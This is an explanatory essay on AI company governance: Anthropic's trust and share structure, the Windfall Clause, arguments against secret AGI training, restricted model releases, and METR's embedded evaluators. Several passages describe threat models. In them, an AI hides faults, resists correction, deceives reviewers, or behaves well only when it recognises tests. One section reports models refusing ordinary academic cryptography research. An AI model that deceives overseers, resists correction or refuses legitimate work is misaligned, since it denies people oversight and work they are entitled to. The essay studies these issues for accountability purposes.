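Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 rather than give their company a nonprofit parent. The trust is a body of five people with no financial stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who drafted the trust, explains that it would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. A company's board chooses and supervises the chief executive, so Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents this power as a way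 to align the whole business with its mission.

The founders helped choose the first trustees. Trustees now choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. In October 2026 the trust was chaired by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was vacant. The law professor Kevin Frazier described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

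AI Lab Watch objected early on, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. According to Fortune, a supermajority of investors still had such a "kill switch" in June 2026. In October, loops (2026) complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement was still not public. Without it, outsiders could not judge how well Anthropic had bound itself.

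Anthropic disclosed much more when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
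| T | The trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote decides most questions that go to shareholders and elects three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four. Anthropic told buyers that their votes would not normally affect any outcome. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but cannot vote those shares on general matters.

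Founder control is common in technology companies. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic is unusual because of its trust. If most of the founders cannot agree how to cast their 50.1%, those votes follow the votes of the Class A shares. The founders lose their share once their joint company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days.

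Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, so the pledges total about $110 billion. The gifts would share the benefits of Anthropic's success without weakening the founders' control. Their combined stake would fall from about 10% of the company to about 2%, but they would keep 50.1% of the general vote.

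### Who could change Anthropic's rules

The trust's powers have no expiry date, but Anthropic can amend them. Stokel-Walker reports that a change would need substantial agreement from several parties. Before the share sale, according to loops, converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of other shareholders. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

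Employees may get to vote on one of the trust's four board seats. When the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve and send the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese article based on a TechCrunch report. The trust can fill the other three seats by itself. The founders can also fill three, so the remaining seat could decide a divided board. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, a founder and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

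In October the trust had still not filled one of its four board seats, which had been vacant since May. That left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three whom it had not. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split the board along those lines.

Giving employees a say has advantages. Many joined because of Anthropic's mission and understand its models better than any trustee could. A few executives would also find it harder to capture the trust if hundreds or thousands of employees could object. But employees usually own shares in their employer, and OpenAI's staff backed Altman in 2023. Their vote on whether to release a product would not be an independent check, because their savings depend on it.

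If most of the founders leave, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups, each serving a three-year term. This would slow anyone trying to replace the directors, including an outsider attempting a takeover. The trust would then have the most power in the company. Mowshowitz thinks its members would provide good general governance but have too little expertise in AI safety.

### Who could stop a model's release

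If Anthropic's executives wanted to release a powerful model that the trustees thought was too dangerous, the trustees could not forbid the release themselves. In its filing, Anthropic expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They could advise against the release and appeal to the four directors they had elected. If those directors agreed, they could outvote the other three and order a delay. If they refused, the trust could replace three of them on its own, and the fourth with the consent of the nominating committee or the employees. The new majority could then stop the release or dismiss the chief executive.

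This might take weeks, but a model can reach millions of users in an afternoon. According to loops, Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But Frazier had not seen any explicit requirement that the board approve a release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but it can do so only indirectly, through the directors.

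At OpenAI, an internal group assesses the model, and then Altman, or someone designated in his place, makes the decision. The Foundation's safety committee can overrule that decision without dismissing anyone.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides on a release | Executives | Altman or a designated substitute |
| Who can order a halt | The board | The board, or the Foundation's safety committee |
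| Who can replace the directors | The trust four, with a possible employee vote on one, and the founders three | The Foundation all of them |
| Who cannot win by voting | Public shareholders and business partners | Microsoft and other outside shareholders |

OpenAI's structure therefore provides a more direct way to halt a release, but Anthropic's trustees are more independent. They hold no Anthropic stock and do not sit on its board, whereas the Foundation's largest asset is OpenAI. A better design would give people with no stake in a release the explicit power to halt it.

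Neither company's outside shareholders could easily force a release by voting, but they have other sources of influence. Several of Anthropic's investors also supply its chips or computing capacity, and its contracts with suppliers cover when it can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay. Zinner puts its commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic needs new products to sell to meet these bills. But it expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale, more than that year's payments, so it could afford a delay of some months if its directors insisted on one.

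Most of the people affected by such a decision would have no part in it. Public benefit corporations must consider them, but Delaware law allows only shareholders with a large enough holding to sue a board for failing to do so. A user who thought Anthropic had neglected humanity's interests could not sue on those grounds without owning enough of its stock.

### The Windfall Clause

A company could also keep its existing structure and promise to share some of its profits. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors, proposed that companies commit in advance to donate a share of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough in AI could have produced them. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, and would especially go toward reducing harm from the AI that generated the profits.

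O'Keefe and his co-authors measure profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They suggest brackets like those of an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its bracket. World output is now about $120 trillion. The table uses the example of a company that earns $3 trillion in a year, or 2.5% of world output.

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Profits in this bracket | Donation |
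|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,800 billion | $360 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $3,000 billion | $370.8 billion |

The company would give away about 12% of its profits, or $45 for every person on Earth. Almost all of this comes from the 20% bracket. A company that earned $150 billion, among the most profitable in the world, would owe only $300 million. Anthropic would owe nothing. Mowshowitz puts its revenue at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11% in the third quarter of 2026, which implies an adjusted operating profit of about $7 billion a year. It would have to earn more than sixteen times as much before the clause applied.

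These high thresholds are supposed to make signing easy. If a company thinks it has one chance in a thousand of earning $3 trillion in a year, the expected cost of the promise for that year is about $370 million, and it gets the goodwill of employees and governments immediately. Once it expects to earn the $3 trillion, the cost rises to about $370 billion. Companies should therefore sign early, and the public should worry about whether they will still honour the promise when it becomes expensive.

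OpenAI's profit caps were the closest thing to a windfall clause at any frontier developer, although they limited investors' total returns rather than taking a share of each year's profits. The caps were part of the company's legal structure, and a nonprofit was set to receive the excess. OpenAI removed them after six years, before they had paid out anything. A contract with an independent party would be harder to remove than a rule inside the company, since the other party would have to agree. But someone would have to fill that role and be able to sue a company worth trillions.

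A company could also keep to the letter of the clause but avoid a windfall by spending everything it earned on data centres and training the next model, so that it reported little or no profit. It would then owe the public nothing, and its power would grow faster than if it had paid dividends. Or it could move profits to a subsidiary that had not signed. A good contract could cover subsidiaries, but it could hardly forbid a growing company to invest. Rivals that had not signed could invest the 12% that an honest signatory gave away.

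In the example, the people handing out the money would have $371 billion to spend in a single year, while rich governments gave about $210 billion in foreign aid in 2024. If the company chose those people, it could reward friendly governments and punish critical ones. A board chosen by governments might favour those governments' own citizens. Equal payments to everyone would leave the least room for favouritism, but they could not pay for things that people need in common, such as defences against an engineered pandemic.

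*Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way between voluntary sharing and taxation, and warns that taxation might not be enough to deal with the profits of an AI monopoly. But companies cannot opt out of taxes, and elected legislators decide how to spend the revenue. The main weakness of taxes here is that the money may stay in the country that collects it. If the United States taxed OpenAI and Anthropic heavily, Americans would benefit and Kenyans might get nothing, even if AI had taken Kenyan jobs. A windfall clause could pay people in every country, which is the strongest reason to want one alongside taxes.

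### Public funds and dividends

In 2026 the companies turned to funds that own shares. These avoid some of the trouble with defining profits, because a fund gains as the company becomes more valuable, even if the company reinvests everything it earns. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million of its own non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. This is more than the Windfall Clause would require from Anthropic at its present size, and it does not depend on the company making extreme profits. However, the fund's percentage is fixed, while the percentage owed under the clause rises with the company's success. Divided equally among everyone on Earth, the $70 billion would provide a single payment of less than $9 each.

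OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in its April policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares. Musk, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, has called for a "universal high income" paid by the federal government. Such plans would make Americans less dependent on the generosity of particular companies. Both leave politicians to settle the hardest question, which is how much the companies or their shareholders should pay.

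Alaska has run a similar scheme since the early 1980s. The state invests part of its oil revenue and pays each resident a yearly dividend, recently around $1,000. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the dividend by about half. Alaskans could sue the governor, though the courts upheld the cut, and they could also argue over it in the legislature and vote for somebody else. People who received a dividend from an AI company's fund would have none of these options unless they also had some control over the fund. Even then, a fund with non-voting shares would have no control over the company.

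## Secret training and restricted release

The public can hold a company to its promises about AGI only if it knows the company has built AGI. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the first AGI would probably stay secret for months, and that keeping it secret would be wrong. The essay defines AGI strictly, as an AI at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task.

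### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months usually passed between a company first having a new capability and announcing it. He expects the delay to grow with AGI, because executives will fear a public backlash, competitors and a shutdown. He also expects secrecy to be easier. Google's censored search engine for China and its work on military drone footage both leaked, but if AI does most of the research, fewer employees will need to know about it. During the delay, the company can use its AGI to build something stronger.

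He expects the insiders to include a few people in the White House. If the president knew nothing and an employee raised the alarm, the government might shut the project down. If the company had already told the president that the technology must not reach China, the president would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor.

One danger is that the insiders lose control of the AI. A few dozen people would check whether it was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Some faults are easy to notice and fix, but others could lead an AI to hide them or resist correction. One such fault could be catastrophic in a system that is more capable than people and has access to everything. Kokotajlo expects hurried research to produce at least a few of these dangerous faults. He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned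 AI that the insiders believe is safe.

Having more reviewers can make a fault much more likely to be noticed. If 30 insiders each have a 1% chance of noticing a particular fault, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. If 1,000 outsiders also look, each with a quarter of an insider's chance, the chance that someone notices it rises to about 94%. This rough calculation assumes that people miss things independently. If the AI can deceive everyone in the same way, extra reviewers help much less.

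The other danger is that the AI does what the insiders want. They would then have unprecedented power, and nobody else would know about it. Forethought considers this kind of exclusive access a coup risk. The insiders might not be especially bad people. Kokotajlo imagines them fearing a trial for reckless decisions they made during the project and asking the AI how to avoid it.

### What he wants companies to disclose

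Kokotajlo is surer of the problem than of his remedies, but he suggests several:

- Chief executives would say publicly that training AGI in secret is unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it.
- Once its models passed set scores on certain tests, a company would publish its best internal results on every important measure of capability.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would have monitored access to every model the company was still using internally.
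- The company would publish a safety case, an argument for why its AI does not endanger the public, keep it up to date and invite comments.
- Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

Companies could start reporting voluntarily, and governments could then make it compulsory. The models' weights and code would stay secret. Kokotajlo accepts that the same few people would still make the decisions, so his proposal would let the public scrutinize AGI development but not control it. He hopes that more kinds of people would at least join the debate, and that a society aware of what was happening would be harder to overpower.

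### Would disclosure help the wrong people?

Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race between companies worse. He changed his mind because he came to believe they were already racing about as hard as they could. He also posted *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on LessWrong, where a reader worried that his measures would still speed up American rivals a great deal, because rivals would learn which research directions worked, find it easier to raise money and be able to train their own models on the leader's outputs.

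Another reader replied that shortening the leader's lead through disclosure matters for safety only if the leader would have used that time to be careful. If disclosure cuts a company's lead from three months to two, the public loses a month of safety work only if the company would have spent that month testing rather than building a stronger model. The reader added that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is going on, while the public lacks a credible source and can dismiss the news as hype.

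Kokotajlo cites the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would cut its funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to learn about an American AGI project in the same way, so secrecy would mainly keep Americans uninformed. The example is good, but it does not show that secrecy is useless. Germany never learned much about the bomb, and the Soviet Union had to recruit spies to get information that a public report would have contained. Strong security also makes secrets harder to steal, and a company can publish a safety case without weakening its security.

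The hardest objection concerns dangerous knowledge. The reader who raised it noted that companies do not give academics versions of their models without safeguards. Others replied that filters could block dangerous requests, and that 10,000 researchers are far fewer than the millions who use a public model. One suggested that humans could check about 0.1% of the conversations. If one researcher in a thousand wanted to misuse the model, that would be ten people. If one of them needed 100 conversations to develop an attack, checkers choosing at random would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any of those conversations. Automatic filters would therefore have to pick out the suspicious ones.

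Another reader doubted that disclosure would spread power. The reader argued that the government would take over AGI once the president understood what it could do, and that nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity into instructions for an AI. Kokotajlo's measures give people who might object a chance to do so before the takeover is complete, but they do not solve the problem of combining everyone's wishes.

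### Who knew, who had access and who decided

Nobody is known to have trained AGI in secret, but in 2026 companies and the US government withheld several models and discoveries because they considered them dangerous.

| Case | Who knew | Who had access | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, from April | The public knew roughly what it could do | Anthropic and the organisations it selected | Anthropic |
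| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The public knew about the models and the order | No customers, after Anthropic withdrew them | The Commerce Department |
| GPT-5.6, first release | The public knew about the model but not the government's testing rules | A limited group of users | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Weaknesses in encryption, from the summer | A few companies and officials until December | A restricted group at the companies, and officials | The companies, in consultation with the government |

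### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it was not going to release and that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described the model's abilities in a 244-page document. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out that the company had never before published such a document for a model it was not selling.

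Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it to repair important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners. Nine are technology or security companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business. The other two are the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

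This was far from secret training, since people outside Anthropic could read about the danger, argue about it and prepare for it. Most of the partners were also sensible choices, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. JPMorganChase is harder to justify. A bank that can repair its own systems early gains an advantage over other banks, whose customers stay exposed for longer.

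Anthropic made these choices by itself. All eleven launch partners are American, and two of them, Amazon and Google, own large stakes in Anthropic. A government or hospital outside the United States had no right to access and nobody to appeal to if Anthropic refused. The partners' job was to look for flaws in software, so their access did little to help the public check how Anthropic itself was using the model. Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers would have had the job of checking that use.

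The protection was also temporary. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that the model could find flaws faster than people could verify, disclose and repair them. Open-weight models usually lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, anyone would be able to download a similar model by October or November. Restricting the model gave defenders a head start of about half a year, which helps only if they repair the flaws in that time.

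### The June order and the unpublished tests

The government took a larger role in June. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would let officials examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which was open only to vetted partners. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

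Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company asking for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Commerce dropped the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, and customers began to regain access the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

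The order shows that a government can withdraw a frontier developer's product from the whole world in a day. Anthropic's trustees could not easily match that control. But such control is hard to check when the reasons for using it are not published. The same order could have come from officials who had found a serious danger, misunderstood a test or wanted to punish the company.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 raises a milder form of this problem, because the company limited the model's first release at the government's request. A company can challenge an order in court, but a request gives it little to challenge, even if it feels unable to refuse. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.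 In November, The Information reported that the administration would not release information about how its testing framework worked (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Officials have good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A company that had them could train its model to pass, and an attacker might learn from them which weaknesses officials feared most. But officials could still publish who runs the tests, how long they may take, what counts as failing and who hears an appeal. Without such published rules, companies cannot show the public what they passed or that officials failed them unfairly. As Chan and colleagues warned, a government could then hold back every company except its favourite.

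The government's role may be larger than these cases suggest. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. It also reports that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which VandeHei compared to "a secret regulatory regime". He approved of the government's approach as "smart, proactive thinking", and it may have prevented real harm, but the public cannot judge decisions about models it has never heard of.

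### The weaknesses in encryption

The NSA was most worried by the discoveries about encryption, which protects bank transfers, private messages and much else on the internet. During the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google began telling the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it.

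On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies did not name the cryptography. The NSA also urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers. Three days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) confirmed that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods and the dates of their discoveries, and restricted access to the findings.

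Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published two other attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other improved on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them helped researchers without endangering anyone. The December weaknesses are in encryption that people rely on now, and replacing it takes far longer than installing a software update. Even Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing their own encryption until the first half of 2027.

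That is a strong case for withholding the methods. Publishing them could have let criminals attack systems whose owners had no time to respond. But withholding them also meant that a small group knew for months that some of the world's encryption was weaker than everyone else believed. Someone in that group could have sold bitcoin before its price fell in December, or tried to read messages that their senders thought were safe.

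The NSA has a conflict of interest, because a weakness that endangers Americans may also help it spy on foreigners. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, reported that the agency was considering a "first look" at significant findings and security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work at AI companies. If the agency could also delay publication, it would have exclusive use of each new attack in the meantime. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the former government technologist Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, a question nobody can answer without access to classified information.

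Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Altman, who in 2023 had called for great scrutiny of AGI projects, defended the government's authority over this work, telling a podcast that it was right to take charge of deciding "who sees what when".

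Academic cryptographers have also lost access. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to attack common encryption. The cryptographer Grubbs (2026) reports in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that models have begun refusing to help colleagues with ordinary research they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. He fears that the NSA could get what it has sought at various times for half a century, an end to independent research in his field, "all in the name of AI safety". Independent researchers are the people best able to check what the companies and the NSA tell the public.

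The case partly fits Kokotajlo's prediction. A few executives and officials kept an important secret for months. However, the secret was something AI had discovered, and the companies disclosed its existence within about half a year. An AGI project improving its own AI could change a great deal in that time.

### Disclosing the danger but not the method

The simplest compromise is to announce that a capability exists without revealing how it works. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic and OpenAI did it with encryption in December. Such an announcement warns defenders and lets the public join the debate. Kokotajlo takes a similar position, since he would publish what models can do but not the models themselves.

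But an announcement can reveal more than its writers intend. The software developer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out that the hidden attack might be on 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken, in the cryptographers' technical sense. Even without such clues, a rival with a good model has reason to look for an attack once it knows that one exists.

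Saying too little can also do harm. Soghoian, who describes both of these guesses, worries that panic will lead to a rushed and expensive replacement of encryption that could take important systems offline. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that by December 5 an American official was reassuring people that they didn't "need to hoard food". A bank that has heard only rumours may replace all its encryption at once or do nothing, whereas knowing which algorithm is weak would let it replace that one first.

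Outsiders also need a way to check claims about methods they cannot see. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and check whether it recovers the secret keys. A company that wanted to hide its code could instead let an outsider create a key and choose a message, and then forge the signature itself. This would prove that the attack worked without revealing how. The test would not help with an attack that is only somewhat faster than earlier ones, or one that needs more computing power than anyone is willing to use. Checking those attacks requires experts who can read the proof.

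### Sharing access with several independent groups

Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak about what they learn. He also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, to speak for the government instead of the NSA. The institute has less reason than the NSA to keep a weakness secret for its own use. Academics have a professional interest in revealing weaknesses, and foreign agencies would have reason to object if the United States left those agencies vulnerable.

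Involving more groups is safer with a model than with a discovery, because groups can share control of a single copy of a model, while each person who understands a mathematical idea can remember it and use it alone. Each additional briefing about a discovery therefore makes a leak more likely. For a discovery like the December one, it makes sense to brief a few people from institutions with different interests, but not hundreds.

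Who chooses the groups also matters. A reader of Kokotajlo's post warned that any safety programme creates a small caste who can use the technology freely and choose their own successors. Project Glasswing had many members, but Anthropic selected them, and members who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it. Soghoian understands that the cryptographers who know about the December findings have promised secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they broke that promise. The cryptographers would be more independent if someone other than the companies and the NSA chose them, and if their access did not depend on staying silent.

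A company can also release a model while holding back its most dangerous abilities. In September OpenAI announced a broad release of its Astra model but at first limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The public gets most of the benefits and can study most of the model's behaviour. This works only if the safeguards are hard to get around, and somebody still has to choose the testers.

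Finally, the secrecy could have a deadline. Security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw privately and publish it after about 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed it. Replacing the world's encryption will take much longer, but the companies could name a date for publishing their methods, perhaps after the most important systems have switched. Someone outside the companies and the NSA should have to approve any extension, since both might want to keep the secret longer than public safety requires.

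## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

A company that keeps dangerous or valuable information secret can let a few outsiders examine and report on it. Anthropic tried this in the autumn of 2026 with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR staff worked inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, which are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. They published their first results within weeks.

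### Amodei's proposal

Amodei (2026) made the promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12. The essay argued that developers must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. One reason it gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

Amodei proposed three steps for the industry. The first was for every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei called this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and he committed Anthropic to it immediately, regardless of what its competitors did.

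Evaluators want to see the training because models have become better at recognising tests. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test may still have misbehaved during training, and the records would show it. In *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*, a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, Сизов (2026) quotes Alexander Meinke of the evaluator Apollo Research, who thinks every company should be able to say whether an AI has ever tried to undermine its own safety training. For now, the public has to trust the companies to look for this and report it honestly. Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI, suggested comparing copies of a model saved at different points in training to find out when a worrying behaviour first appeared.

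Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. By law, a bank cannot send its supervisors away or refuse to show them its books, and regulators can order it to change its practices. METR has none of these powers. Supervisors can fail even with these powers. In 2012 dozens of government examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, and the bank still lost about $6 billion on trades they had not stopped.

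The media scholar Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Anthropic's lead is a good reason to be suspicious of a slowdown it designs, since the slowdown could preserve that lead. It is a weaker objection to embedded evaluators, who might embarrass Anthropic as easily as any other company.

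Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. At first, neither company said which evaluators it would admit or what they could see or publish. The evaluators TechCrunch interviewed welcomed the pledges but wanted the details settled, ideally by law. Otherwise they would not know whether they were watchdogs or contractors working on the companies' terms. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported on a letter, backed by Geoffrey Hinton, that listed conditions for the companies to meet first.

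### The October terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees received company computers, workspace in Anthropic's offices, and access to internal tools and systems. Their access is almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may then tell readers that Anthropic has removed information and comment on how much it matters.

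In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything that bears on safety. Some of the information would help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Evaluators would therefore see this information on the public's behalf and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

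Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR meets this standard fairly well. It took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn work, though it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, and in August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is a less obvious choice because it partners with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers. It is far too large to depend on that partnership, but it would still have something to lose from a harsh report.

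### METR on the August risk report

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be hidden from the public. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

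In its next risk report, published on August 14, Anthropic estimated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

On October 20 METR published an outside review of the section containing that estimate. A review of the section on automated research followed on November 5, together with a longer study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

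The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure in the August report was that, for eleven months, Anthropic's filters against helping people make biological weapons had not run on 133 million conversations with contractors. The disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons, which neither of METR's reviews covers.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, the question that matters most for a decisive advantage. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*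 (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It had data on models that Anthropic never released, and could date them by the day most employees got access. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including the unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely.

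| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Test scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Test scores, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Test scores, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

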